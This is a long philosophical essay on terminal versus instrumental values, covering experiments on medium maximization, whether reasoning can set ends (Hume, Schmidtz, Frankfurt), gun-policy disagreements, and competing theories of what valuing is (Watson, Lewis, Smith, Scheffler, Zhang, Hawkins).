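It is easier to see what people were originally pursuing if an experimenter invents the means. Hsee and colleagues (2003) did this with points in *Medium Maximization*. They define a "medium" as something, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and that has no value of its own but can be exchanged for something they want.

An AcaWiki summary of the paper *Medium maximization* describes one of its four experiments. Some students could work for six minutes and get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or work for seven minutes and get a gallon of pistachio. Vanilla is generally more popular, and about three quarters chose the shorter task. Other students had nearly the same choice, but earned 60 points for the six-minute task or 100 for the seven-minute task. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half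 of this group chose the longer task. The points had no other use, so the extra minute got these students only the flavour that most of the other group had turned down.

Hsee and colleagues explain such results by three illusions. First, a medium can make an option look better than it is. For example, 100 points look much better than 60, even if the ice cream they buy is no better. Second, a medium can make an uncertain option look certain. If a job pays exactly 100 points, but the points buy only a lottery ticket, the certainty of the points may make the worker forget that he can't be sure of a prize. Third, a medium can hide diminishing returns from extra effort. If every hour earns another 10 points, the tenth hour looks as worthwhile as the first, even if the best prizes cost only 50.

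Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite this work as evidence that people pay attention to a medium itself, not only to what it will let them consume. They connect it with older research which found that people respond to the stated amounts of prices and wages even when the real value stays the same. For example, a worker might be happier with a 2 per cent rise when prices go up by 4 per cent than with no rise when prices go up by 2 per cent, although he can buy about 2 per cent less in either case.

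The ice cream experiment doesn't show that the students came to value points for their own sake. They exchanged their points for ice cream, which a miser would not have done. If they were under an illusion, they had misjudged how good a means the points were, not gained a new end. Some may not even have made a mistake, because a student who saw that pistachio required more points could reasonably have guessed that it was the better ice cream, just as a diner might expect more from the expensive wine on a menu.

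*Overearning* (2013), by Hsee and three colleagues, describes a later experiment that came closer to Mill's miser. People could listen to pleasant music or earn chocolates by interrupting it with an unpleasant noise. They knew in advance that they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked afterwards but couldn't take any home. Those who could earn chocolates quickly earned more than twice as many as they went on to eat, so they put up with noise for chocolates they never used.

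Hsee and his colleagues call this "mindless accumulation" and think people kept earning until they were tired, not until they had enough. Some may also have overestimated how many chocolates they would want. Neither explanation requires anyone to have valued the chocolates for their own sake. Someone who did would presumably have been sorry to leave them on the table, while someone who had merely lost count would have stopped earning if reminded how many he had.

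## Can people reason about terminal values, or only about means?

Mill's miser did not come to love money by reasoning. On a common view, he could learn by reasoning how to get more banknotes, or that no shop will accept them, but not that he should love something else. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) quotes Bertrand Russell's blunt version of this view, that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

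Elijah Millgram's doctoral thesis, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), attacks the view that people can reason only about means, but explains its appeal. It is hard to see what could support a conclusion about what to do, except that the action serves a desire the person already has. On this view, people can reason about how to get what they want, but they seem to have nothing to start from when they ask what to want.

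### What Hume said

Philosophers usually trace the view that people can reason only about means to Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume says a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a man hears the cat and fears a burglar. Or the person may choose a means that won't work because he is wrong about causes and effects. If he has made neither mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn what he wants.

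Hume notoriously says that it does not conflict with reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. His next example is someone who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so Hume did not mean that selfishness is reasonable. He could still condemn the first man as a monster, though not for reasoning badly.

Modern followers of Hume often add a claim he doesn't make, that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. Hume says that someone who wants a piece of fruit for its taste stops wanting it when he learns that it tastes bad, but this describes how desires change, not how they should. He even says that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. According to *Practical Nihilism*, Hume holds that nothing could count as an argument that anyone ought to do anything.

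His claim is also narrower than Russell's. He denies that reason can condemn a desire that involves no false belief, but this leaves open the possibility that someone could acquire a new terminal value by reasoning from something they already want.

Some philosophers treat taking the means to one's ends as a matter of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to do from what he has reason to do. A man who intends to poison his aunt but won't buy any poison is incoherent, though most people would say he has no reason to buy it. Smith (2004), in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, says the requirement is for coherence between a person's non-instrumental desires and his beliefs about means, and adds that it may be only one of several such requirements. If there are others, some might apply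 to terminal values directly.

### Deciding what a vague end amounts to

Aristotle said that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of an essay, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and David Wiggins developed a similar idea in the 1970s. Wiggins pointed out that people often have only a vague idea of what they want, such as a satisfying job or an amusing evening. They can't yet look for the means to it, because they don't know what would count as getting it. *Practical Nihilism* makes the same point about education, which we don't know how to measure, mostly because we don't understand what it is.

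Suppose a young man wants a good career. He takes this to mean good pay and regular promotion, so he joins an insurance company. Three years later he has been promoted twice but dreads going to work. He notices that the only work he feels proud of is the kitchen he built for his sister. He also hates having a boss and misses seeing his friends in the evenings. He decides that, for him, a good career means making things well, working for himself and finishing by six. Now he can look for means to that end, so he asks a local joiner to train him.

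Philosophers call this specification. One worry is that it is arbitrary, since the man could have decided that a good career was whatever he was already doing. In his doctoral thesis, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson answers that people should specify an end in the way that best fits all their other ends, aided by a trained perception of their situation. Joinery fits the man's pride in the kitchen, his dislike of bosses and his friendships. Richardson argues that people can specify their ultimate ends in this way too.

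Schmidtz denies that this kind of thinking assesses final ends, his term for things people pursue for their own sake. Someone who wants exercise can run two miles or ride an exercise bike. He can choose by asking which is easier on his knees and whether the bike's noise will bother the neighbours, without asking whether to exercise. Similarly, the joiner never asked whether to want a good career.

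But "exercise" is already clear enough that running and cycling both count. The joiner had no such standard for a good career. Suppose his twin brother started with the same vague wish and the same beliefs about jobs, but decided that a good career was one that helped people in trouble, and became a nurse. Each brother may now love his own kind of work for its own sake and turn down the other's, even if it paid more. If so, they have different terminal values, although both still want a good career. In the formal model of choice, their original wish left part of the utility function unspecified, and they have filled it in differently.

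A defender of Hume can say that each brother has only discovered what he already wanted. This is plausible for the joiner, who was proud of the kitchen long before he thought about changing jobs, but less so if he could easily have made the opposite choice. Specification can therefore give people new terminal values, but it works within the old ones and gives nobody a reason to abandon them.

### Choosing an end for a reason

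Schmidtz thinks people can go further and choose a final end for a reason. His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her aim of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends.

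Schmidtz argues that even if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery need not be only a means, because her reasons for choosing an end need not be her reasons for pursuing it. If she had become a surgeon for the prestige, she would have no reason to carry on once she stopped caring about prestige. But if she wanted to settle on a career, she has already done so, and she no longer needs that aim in order to have a reason to operate. Schmidtz adds that he may have cultivated his own love of writing because it would help him get a university job, yet he could still want to write after he retires.

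A critic might say that Kate operates because she still values having a career. Schmidtz distinguishes valuing something from having it as a goal. He values his car whether or not it is safely parked, but he chases it only if the brake fails and it rolls downhill. In the same way, Kate can be glad to have a career without still trying to get one.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns a broader aim. Schmidtz thinks choosing a career, a husband or a cause is a way of finding something to live for, and nobody finishes doing that the way Kate finishes choosing a career. She might therefore operate in order to have something to live for. Schmidtz replies that a person can already have so much to live for that she would regretfully turn down a wonderful new project. That is true, but many devoted surgeons have not reached that point. A better test is what Kate would do if she learned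 that flying planes would give her just as much to live for. Surgery is still a means if she would happily leave her patients for an equally absorbing job, but if she would miss the surgery itself, she values it for its own sake.

So Kate can acquire a new terminal value through reasoning, even though the reasoning was about how to achieve something she already wanted. Schmidtz accepts this, and claims only that it can be rational to choose a final end, not that the end is rational in itself. This is all compatible with Hume's view, but not with Russell's.

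Schmidtz also tries to explain why people should want something to live for. Having it strengthens their will to survive, and surviving lets them pursue it. This is a circle, but not everything in it is only a means, because Kate pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz compares the instinct to survive to a launching pad, which people need at the start and then leave behind. He thinks that once each part is justified, the whole needs no further justification.

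He concedes, however, that the argument can't begin with someone who has no desire to live, unless another desire takes its place, such as a wish to be happy or to avoid boredom. Reasoning can change all the desires a person starts with, but it has to start from some desire.

### Does it matter that ends are useful?

Having terminal values is useful if people need something to live for. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (first published in 1992), Frankfurt (2009) begins with the familiar idea that a means gets its value from the end it serves. He argues that ends are useful too, because people with nothing to aim at have nothing important to do and become bored.

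As Schmidtz reports, Frankfurt imagines someone who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life spent pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complicated and varied work. If he is right, the work is more than a means to the result, and one benefit of having an end is that it gives people such work to do.

*The Paradox of the End* draws a more radical conclusion from a similar idea. If happiness and meaning come from striving, and striving stops when people succeed, then people should both try to reach their goals and try not to. The goal is really a means to striving, which is the end.

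This doesn't follow, because the usefulness comes from caring about the goal. Schmidtz gives the example of people who build model ships. They want a delicate challenge, and the hobby would lose its point if a ship took only a moment to assemble. But they also want a beautiful ship, and if they didn't care how it turned out, gluing on tiny pieces of rigging would be a chore. The hobby gives them a purpose partly because they value the ship for its own sake, so the ship can be both a terminal and an instrumental value, as health can.

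In some cases, what seems to be an end is only a means. If a builder would happily abandon his half-finished ship for a jigsaw puzzle that absorbed him just as much, he wanted the absorption, and the ship was a way to get it.

People usually can't love something at will, even if loving it would be useful. Frankfurt says in *The Reasons of Love* that what we love is not up to us. Moran (2007) replies in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love* that very little is under our immediate control. He gets himself to work most days, but deciding to go isn't enough to get him there. Schmidtz likewise thinks that people grow into their commitments step by step. A bored widower who can't simply decide to love the cello can take lessons in the hope of coming to love it.

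### Making one's values fit together

Frankfurt doubts that anyone can ask how to live without first knowing what he cares about. He would need a standard for telling better lives from worse ones, and choosing that standard would already answer the question. Moran replies that a scientist also begins with beliefs and standards that he hasn't proved, and that starting this way makes an inquiry circular only if he can never correct them. Moran thinks a person can likewise start with what he cares about and still change it.

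He might do so when his values conflict. Schmidtz gives the example of Bob, who thinks that being high on drugs is good in itself. Bob realises that a drug habit would make him less able to pursue anything else, and that nobody could depend on him, so he decides against it. But he may still think that being high is good in itself and have concluded only that he would have to give up too much for it. The man with the sick sister would let her die to save the Earth without caring about her any less. If Bob is like that man, he has weighed his terminal values without changing them.

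A better example of revision is a man who cares about the suffering of prisoners, hungry strangers and his neighbour's dog, but not about the suffering of pigs. A friend asks him what the difference is. It can't be that pigs are far away, because the strangers are too, and it can't be that pigs aren't human, because the dog isn't either. He can't find a difference that he thinks matters. Over the next few months, he begins to care about what happens to pigs.

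If he had always cared about suffering as such and had never thought about pigs, he has applied an old terminal value to a new case. But if he used to care about prisoners, strangers and dogs separately, his concern for everything that suffers is new, and he didn't adopt it as a means to anything. We could test this by asking how he would have reacted a year earlier to news of a suffering octopus. If he would have minded at once, he probably cared about suffering all along.

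In the second case, he has changed a terminal value by reasoning that was not about means. But he could also have made his values fit together by ceasing to care about the dog, and coherence doesn't determine which change he should make. He will probably keep whichever concern is stronger, and a follower of Hume can say that the choice then depended on his feelings.

It is also unclear how much coherence people need. Moran agrees that desires shouldn't defeat one another, but sees no obvious need for more unity than that. Someone can care about tennis and global warming in quite different ways, and enjoy both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker. Richardson's advice to look for the best fit among all one's ends requires more unity than this. *Practical Nihilism* raises the deeper doubt that our judgements about what is good may be so badly wrong that checking them against one another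 doesn't help.

Hume's man who would rather destroy the world than scratch his finger could have coherent values. Kantians think he is still making a mistake, because some ends are obligatory whatever else a person cares about. Herman's *Obligatory Ends* (2007) defends general duties of this kind, such as relieving suffering and developing oneself. If she is right, the man has a duty to care about some of the people he would destroy. But Hume would not accept that reason alone can set such an end, so Kantians can answer him only if they also show where the duty comes from.

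### Do thoughts about means already include a view of the end?

All these arguments assume that people can at least work out the means to an end without judging the end itself. O'Connell (2024) denies this in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*. Most philosophers assume that whether one action is a means to another doesn't depend on what the agent thinks is worth pursuing. O'Connell argues that, if they were right, we couldn't explain how people identify the means to their ends. In his view, a person's reasons for acting partly determine what counts as a means, because they show what that person thinks is good about the end.

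Suppose a woman wants to see her father, who is in hospital. Whether a video call is a means to her end depends on why she wants to see him. It is if she wants to check that he looks well, but not if she wants to hold his hand. O'Connell concludes that people must think of their final ends as intrinsically good to find the means to them. According to a summary of his article, he considers this a challenge to both Hume's followers and decision theory, which explain action by desires or preferences alone.

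A decision theorist can reply that the woman's utility function gives a high number to outcomes in which she holds her father's hand. She needs to know exactly what she wants, but she doesn't need to think it is good. Similarly, a smoker who despises his habit can still work out that he needs his lighter and go and find it. O'Connell might say that the smoker sees some good in the relief smoking brings, but it is hard to show that he must see any good in it.

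Korsgaard made a related argument about the will. According to Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, she holds that anyone who really wills an end treats it as good, and that this gives him a reason to take the means. G. A. Cohen's counterexample is a Mafioso who has resolved to kill someone and seems committed to the means, however wicked the plan. Kong objects that Korsgaard confuses the standards of effective action with those of morality, which makes it harder to criticise effective action from an independent moral standpoint. The case is less of a problem for O'Connell's claim, because the Mafioso may mistakenly think the killing is good.

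Even if O'Connell is right, the woman need not have reached her view of what is good by reasoning. But thinking about the video call can show her that she wants to hold her father's hand. She started by looking for a means and came to a clearer idea of her end, much as the joiner did.

### Arguing about guns

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky uses gun control to show how people mistake disagreements about means for disagreements about ends. One person says banning guns would reduce crime, and another says it would increase crime. They both think crime is bad, so they disagree about a fact. In an angry argument, though, each may decide that the other doesn't mind people getting killed. Yudkowsky contrasts this with arguments about female circumcision, which he doesn't think are about the best way to achieve a shared goal.

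The research organisation RAND surveyed 173 researchers, advocates and analysts about gun policy. *Survey of gun policy experts finds wide disagreement remains* (2021) reports that they fell into two camps, one favouring tighter rules and the other looser ones. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* traces such differences mainly to beliefs about what the policies would do. Both groups overwhelmingly preferred the policies they thought would reduce firearm suicides and homicides.

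This supports Yudkowsky, but experts may not be typical of the people who argue about guns. The survey also doesn't show whether beliefs shape preferences or the reverse. A man who would hate to give up his rifle may persuade himself that bans don't work.

Yudkowsky adds that reducing crime is not a terminal value either, because people want less crime for the sake of lives and happiness. A supporter of gun rights may want less crime and also want freedom, which he may value for its own sake or for what it brings.

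Suppose Ruth and Dan both value human life and the freedom to own a gun, each for its own sake. Ruth thinks the loss of freedom under a ban would be as bad as 50 deaths a year, while Dan thinks it would be as bad as 500.

| Lives the ban would save each year | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| 100 | Supports it | Opposes it |
| 1,000 | Supports it | Supports it |

If Ruth and Dan both expect the ban to save 100 lives, they agree on the facts but disagree about the ban, because they give different weights to the same values. If they both expect it to save 1,000, they agree about the ban even though their weights still differ. If Ruth expects 1,000 and Dan expects 20, good evidence that the figure is 1,000 would end their argument. With good evidence that it is 100, they would still disagree because of their different weights.

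Yudkowsky suggests finding out which kind of disagreement they have by asking questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" Ruth can say whether she would still want the ban if it led to more killings. Dan can say whether he would accept it if it saved 1,000 lives. If he would reject it however many lives it saved, he can consider whether he would still object if guns were useless against burglars and tyrants. If he would, he seems to value the freedom to own a gun for its own sake.

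Yudkowsky warns that such questions can mislead, because Dan may not really accept the supposition and may answer as if the ban were bound to fail. His reaction to real evidence would be more informative. According to We Are The Mighty, RAND's review of studies published from 1995 to 2024 found the strongest evidence for laws that require people to store guns where children can't get them. These laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. Someone who opposed such a law only because he thought it wouldn't work would have good reason to change his mind. If he accepts the evidence but still objects to the government telling him how to keep a gun in his own home, he probably cares about something besides safety.

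Even then, Ruth and Dan can go on reasoning about freedom. She can ask him what he means by it, since people who are afraid to walk home at night are also less free in one sense. She can also ask why he accepts licences for drivers but not for gun owners. He may change his mind about one of them. Or he may reply that people don't need cars to resist a tyrant, and they can then look at whether privately owned guns have ever stopped one.

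## What separates valuing something from merely desiring it?

People often want things without valuing them. Suppose Dan's neighbour has a dog that barks all night, and at four in the morning Dan wants to shoot it. He doesn't think shooting it would be even slightly good, and he wouldn't mention it if someone asked him what he values. So valuing must involve something more than wanting, or something different from it.

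### Where wanting and valuing come apart

*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) gives two similar examples. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Watson stresses that neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. In the formal model of choice, the act would not get even a small positive number.

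A person can be just as opposed to a desire that lasts for years. Watson compares two men who desire sex but abstain from it. One values sex because he thinks it is good, but he expects a life without it to be more fulfilling, so he believes he is giving something up. The other doesn't value sex. He thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, sees no reason at all to satisfy them, and doesn't think he loses anything by abstaining.

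Watson admits that such cases may be rare, since even the second man might have to grant that sex would be pleasant. More often, people value what they want, but want it more than they value it. A father may think that putting his daughter to bed matters more than having another drink with his friends, and still want the drink more.

An unsatisfied desire is unpleasant, but Watson argues that this gives a person a reason only to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would. If a pill could calm the squash player down, he would no longer have a reason to hit his opponent. But someone who misses her friends doesn't usually want a pill that would stop her missing them.

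Depression can produce the opposite case. Imagine a woman who has sung in a choir for twenty years but hasn't been to a rehearsal since she became depressed. She still thinks the choir is one of the best things in her life, but she has no desire to go. It seems wrong to say that she has stopped valuing the choir, but also a little odd to say that she values it exactly as before.

These cases affect what counts as a terminal value. The mother wants to drown her baby, but not as a means to anything else. If people valued whatever they wanted for its own sake, drowning the baby would be one of her terminal values.

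### Two sources of motivation

Watson traces the difference between valuing and desiring back to Plato. Unlike Hume, Plato thought that reason judges how good the results of an action would be, and that these judgements can move people to act. Hunger, anger and fear move people too, but they arise whether or not a person thinks anything good will come of acting on them.

Watson therefore describes two systems. A person's "valuational system" is the set of considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, lead him to judge what he should do all things considered. His "motivational system" is the set of considerations that actually move him to act. His values are the principles and ends that, if he were calm and not deceiving himself, he would say make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

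A person's values and motivations overlap a good deal, because someone who never feels inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, doesn't really hold it. But when they differ, a person can act intentionally without doing what he most values. Watson thinks this is why a kleptomaniac's thefts are not free.

The difference between valuing and desiring lies in why people want something, not in what they want. A man may want the same meal because he is hungry, because he enjoys food or because he wants to stay healthy. The difference is also not one between bodily appetites and nobler feelings. Someone whose parents taught him that divorce is always wrong may shrink from it, and even call it wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson says that this man doesn't value staying married, although he talks as if he did.

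People can also value their appetites. If a tasteless capsule could nourish people and permanently end their hunger, most would feel they had lost something by taking it. They value eating partly because they get hungry, but being hungry is not the same as valuing food.

Watson's definition depends on what people would say when calm because a strong desire can temporarily affect their judgement. The squash player might think for a second that his opponent deserves to be hit. Depression makes this condition harder to apply. A depressed woman may say calmly, for months, that nothing is worth doing, and take it back when she recovers. The singer is an easier case because she still thinks the choir is worthwhile. Watson can say she values it as long as she would feel inclined to go in suitable circumstances, which presumably include being well.

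Watson also says that to value something is to think it good, and that anyone who thinks a thing good thereby desires it. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, gives an apparent counterexample. A music lover becomes convinced in a college course that death metal has musical merit. She goes to several concerts, but decides that the music isn't worth the headaches and never listens to it again. She thinks death metal is good, but she doesn't value it. According to Zhang, Watson himself argued in 1987 that valuing something and judging it good are different.

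### Desires about desires

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. The mother is horrified by her urge and doesn't want to have it, so she doesn't value drowning her baby. The singer wishes she still wanted to go to rehearsals, so she values the choir. Lewis's definition gives plausible answers in both cases without mentioning what anyone thinks is good. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) say in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that Harry Frankfurt's similar theory appeals to many people because it explains what it is to think something valuable without using the idea of value.

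Watson mentions an example of Frankfurt's that poses a problem for Lewis's definition. A man is curious about addiction and wants to know what it is like to crave heroin. He wants to desire heroin, but he doesn't want to act on the desire, and he need not see any value in the drug. Lewis's definition as it stands implies that he values heroin.

An obvious repair is to count wanting to desire something only if the person wants the desire for its own sake. This excludes the curious man, who wants the craving only to learn what it is like. But it would also exclude the singer if she wanted her old enthusiasm back only because her doctor said it would help her recover, even if she thought as highly of the choir as ever.

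Watson's criticism of Frankfurt also applies to Lewis. People deciding what to do usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. They may conclude that they should do something they have never wanted to do, and only then wish that they wanted to do it. Likewise, the singer probably thinks rehearsals are worthwhile, and that is why she wishes she wanted to go. If so, her wish is evidence that she values the choir, but valuing the choir doesn't consist in having that wish.

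### Beliefs and policies about reasons

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in the 1990s that valuing is a kind of belief. On his view, to value an activity is to believe that one has a reason to pursue it, which means believing that one would want to pursue it if one were fully rational. The singer still believes this about the choir, but she lacks the desire she thinks she would have if she were fully rational, as often happens in depression. This explains why we say she still values the choir and also think something has gone wrong.

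Smith's version also fits the case of the music lover better. She believes that death metal is good music, but since it gives her headaches, she need not believe that she has any reason to listen to it. But suppose earplugs prevent the headaches. Because people she trusts say the music is rewarding, she might now admit that she has some reason to listen, and still not care about it. Zhang explains that the music lover knows about the music's merits only from other people and doesn't respond to them herself.

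Some people also seem to value things they don't believe are good. Zhang cites Kubala, who discusses guilty pleasures such as trashy television. A man might plan his evenings around a programme he sincerely considers rubbish, and be upset when the channel cancels it. Smith could reply that the man believes he has a reason to relax, or that he merely likes the programme. The second reply is less convincing if the man has kept every episode and joined a campaign to bring it back.

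Michael Bratman focuses on people's commitments. As Sayre-McCord and Smith explain, he holds that a desire is a person's own if she has a policy of treating it as a source of reasons, and he has used similar ideas to explain valuing. Such policies help people organise their lives over months and years.

Suppose a woman thinks learning the piano and learning Italian are equally worthwhile, but has time for only one and chooses the piano. She then treats her wish to practise as a reason to stay at home on a free evening, and gives no weight to her occasional wish to study Italian. After a year or so, most people would say that she values the piano more, though she still thinks the two are equally good. Her policy of counting one wish as a reason and not the other can explain this better than a belief about what is good. The singer can have a similar policy, if she keeps her Tuesdays free for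 the choir and would count it as a reason not to move away.

Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone could have a policy of this kind while believing that the desire gives him no reason at all. If he could, they doubt that treating the desire as if it gave him a reason would make it his own in any important sense. If he couldn't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to believing that the desire gives him a reason. The pianist example offers a partial reply, since she believes that both her wishes give her reasons and her policy settles how much weight each gets. Bratman would then still need the belief, but the policy would add the weights.

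### Where feelings come in

Samuel Scheffler combined several of these ideas in 2010. On his account, a person who values something believes that it is valuable, is prone to various emotions about it, considers those emotions appropriate, and tends to treat considerations about it as reasons to act. A man who values his friendship with an old colleague, for example, thinks the friendship is worth having, feels hurt when the colleague forgets his birthday, thinks he is right to feel hurt, and sees the colleague's illness as a reason to visit.

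The music lover has the belief but not the rest, since she wouldn't mind if every death metal band split up. The singer's case is less clear. She still has the belief, but she no longer looks forward to rehearsals or feels sorry to miss them. If depression is only preventing her from feeling these emotions, she may still be prone to them, just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. If it has destroyed the tendency, she has lost part of what it takes to value the choir. Scheffler's account best explains why people hesitate to say whether she values the choir, because it allows someone to have some elements of valuing and lack others.

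Rossi and colleagues reject theories that identify valuing with desires, desires about desires, beliefs, caring, or a combination of these. In their view, to value something is to have a sentiment towards it. Philosophers often use "sentiment" for a deep-rooted tendency to have certain emotions. Someone who loves her brother, for example, is glad when he gets a job and worried when he doesn't phone. Since there are many types of sentiment, Rossi and colleagues conclude that there are equally many ways of valuing. This could explain why it feels so different to value a brother, a mountain and an opponent's skill.

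"Sentiment" can also have the opposite meaning. *Value and the regulation of the sentiments* (2013) uses it for fairly brief bouts of feeling, such as a fit of anger. The theory would be much less plausible with this meaning, because the squash player's rage would be a way of valuing something.

A person can reject even a lasting sentiment. The woman whose parents raised her to despise idleness still feels contempt for it, although she thinks the contempt is foolish. If valuing requires only a sentiment, she values hard work, or at least disvalues idleness. Rossi and colleagues could accept this and point out that people sometimes value what they think is worthless, as the man with his television programme seems to. But he enjoys the programme and would miss it, whereas she would be glad to be rid of her contempt.

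All these accounts rule out the mother's urge, so her case can't show which of them is right. They differ more about the singer, the music lover and the woman who despises idleness:

| What valuing consists in | Does the singer value the choir? | Does the music lover value death metal? | Does the woman value hard work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting it as part of a good life | Yes, if she would feel drawn to it when well | No | No |
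| Wanting to want it | Yes, if she wishes she wanted to go | No, unless she wishes she liked it | No |
| Believing one has a reason to pursue it | Yes | Only if she thinks she has a reason to listen | No |
| A policy of treating the desire for it as a reason | Yes, while she keeps the policy | No | No |
| Belief, emotions and a tendency to see reasons | Perhaps only partly | No, she has only the belief | No, she has only the emotions |
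| A lasting sentiment | Yes, if her affection survives | No | Apparently yes |

### How the parts fit together

A person can have several of the elements in Scheffler's account without those elements being closely connected. Zhang imagines three people eating ice cream sandwiches. One of them, Peta, thinks they are delicious and a good source of vitamins, but she is eating one only because her friends bet that she would. She rarely wants one unless there is a bet, or she craves a snack and there is nothing else in the freezer. She desires the sandwich and thinks it good, which is enough for valuing it in what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls a thin sense. Zhang calls her attitude "one-off valuing" and doubts that it is valuing at all.

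Peta values eating the sandwich as a means to winning the bet, but she doesn't value the sandwich for the qualities she thinks make it good.

Peter eats a sandwich every Sunday because he thinks it is delicious and good for him, and he would be disappointed if he had to stop. He wants the sandwich for the same reasons he thinks it is good, and his emotions respond to those reasons too. Zhang calls this "thin valuing", a stricter use of "valuing" than Mele's, and thinks it may be the most common kind.

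The requirement that the reasons match is useful beyond the ice cream example. A businessman might believe that hospitals are good because they heal the sick, want to pay for a new ward so that it will carry his name, and feel proud when it opens. He has a belief, a desire and an emotion, all directed at the ward. But if the hospital refused to put his name on it, he would lose interest, and we would conclude that he had not valued the ward for healing people.

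Petra is a connoisseur. She studies the history of desserts, travels to try new kinds of ice cream, and would feel a great loss if she had to give it up. Zhang says that she values ice cream "thickly", which means that her valuing involves everything Peter's attitude does, but also partly makes her who she is and expresses it. Peter would laugh at the idea that ice cream was part of who he was. On a hot day he might want a sandwich far more than she does, so the difference isn't one of strength. In Zhang's story, Peter later asks Petra for advice, starts visiting ice cream shops wherever he travels, makes new friends, and gradually comes to value ice cream thickly too.

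Thick valuing differs from having a terminal value. Someone can value a thing for its own sake without it being part of who they are, as Peter seems to value the taste of his sandwich. Something valued mainly as a means can also be a large part of who someone is. A doctor might devote her life to a vaccine, build her friendships and daily routine around it, and still value it only because it protects children.

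The weak point is the notion of who someone is, which Zhang calls "practical identity". Zhang explains it mainly through examples like these and leaves a full account of it for later work. If the only evidence that ice cream is part of Petra's identity were that she values it thickly, the definition would tell us very little. Better evidence would be how much of her life would have to change if she lost her sense of taste. Zhang adds that someone indoctrinated since childhood may value something thickly even though the value isn't his own.

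### Does wanting something make it look good?

Watson thinks a desire includes no view about what is good. But on an old and still popular view, part of wanting something is that it seems good to you, which is called wanting it "under the guise of the good". Hawkins defends a version of this view in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, applying it to desires that simply come to people rather than those they acquire by recognising reasons. If she is right, even the squash player's desire includes a favourable view of the blow, and desiring is closer to valuing than Watson supposed.

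Hawkins's main argument is that desires make sense of what people do. She builds on the work of Warren Quinn, who imagined a man with an urge to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man feels pushed to turn the knob but sees no point in doing so. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to avoid silence. Most desires aren't like this. Someone who wants to swim on a hot day sees something attractive in the water, which explains why she finds it natural to get in.

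Watson's story of a mother who wants to drown her baby is the standard objection to the view that wanting something means believing it to be good. On that view, she would believe that drowning her baby was good. She presumably also believes that it would be terrible, so she would be contradicting herself, but she seems tempted rather than confused. One could say that she believes only that it would be good if the crying stopped. Hawkins replies that this changes the example, because the mother would then want quiet, not to drown the baby. Many exhausted parents who have such thoughts may want only quiet, but the objection holds if a few do not.

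David Velleman worries that the view makes people seem too earnest, as if they were always pursuing something worthwhile. Hawkins illustrates this with Frances, a young badger in a children's book who likes to make her lunch "come out even". She rotates among her sandwich, pickle, chocolate bar and milk, taking the same number of bites or sips of each, so that she finishes them all together. She enjoys this ritual, but it would be strange to say that she believes it has worth.

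A more plausible version compares desire with perception. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, drowning her baby might seem good to the mother for a moment, although she never believes it is. Valuing, or at least the belief it involves, would then differ from desire much as believing the stick is bent differs from seeing it as bent. The depressed singer would be the reverse of the mother, because she believes rehearsals are good but they no longer seem good to her.

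Velleman has another objection, which the comparison with perception doesn't resolve. Small children want things before they have the concept "good", and adults teach them the concept partly by training desires they already have. Frances's sister Gloria is a toddler who can hardly talk, but she wants many things. If something can seem good only to someone who has the concept, perhaps nothing seems good to Gloria. Hawkins responds by proposing a simpler kind of evaluative thought, and points out that psychologists have found evidence of simple forerunners of concepts in children under two.

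Under Hawkins's proposal, desiring would still differ from valuing. A biscuit can seem good to a toddler who has no view about whether biscuits are worth wanting, no plans involving them and no sense that it is right to be upset when they run out. The proposal would, however, make Watson's examples of the mother and the squash player less extreme, and the man with the radios would be the clearest case of an urge with nothing evaluative in it.

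### Do people ascribe good values more readily?

On all the accounts above, whether a person values something depends only on that person's psychology. Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder tested whether ordinary people use the word "value" this way. In one of their stories, Jim lives in a culture where most people believe in racial equality. He agrees that he ought to advance everyone's interests equally, but he sometimes feels pulled the other way and does things that foster discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling this pull.

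In the other story, most people in Jim's culture are extremely racist, and he agrees that he ought to favour his own race. But he sometimes feels pulled towards equality and does things that foster it, and he wishes he could stop feeling that pull. In each story he rejects the pull, so neither Smith nor Lewis would say that he values what he is drawn towards. Knobe and Roedder found that people tended to say that Jim valued equality in this story but did not value discrimination in the first.

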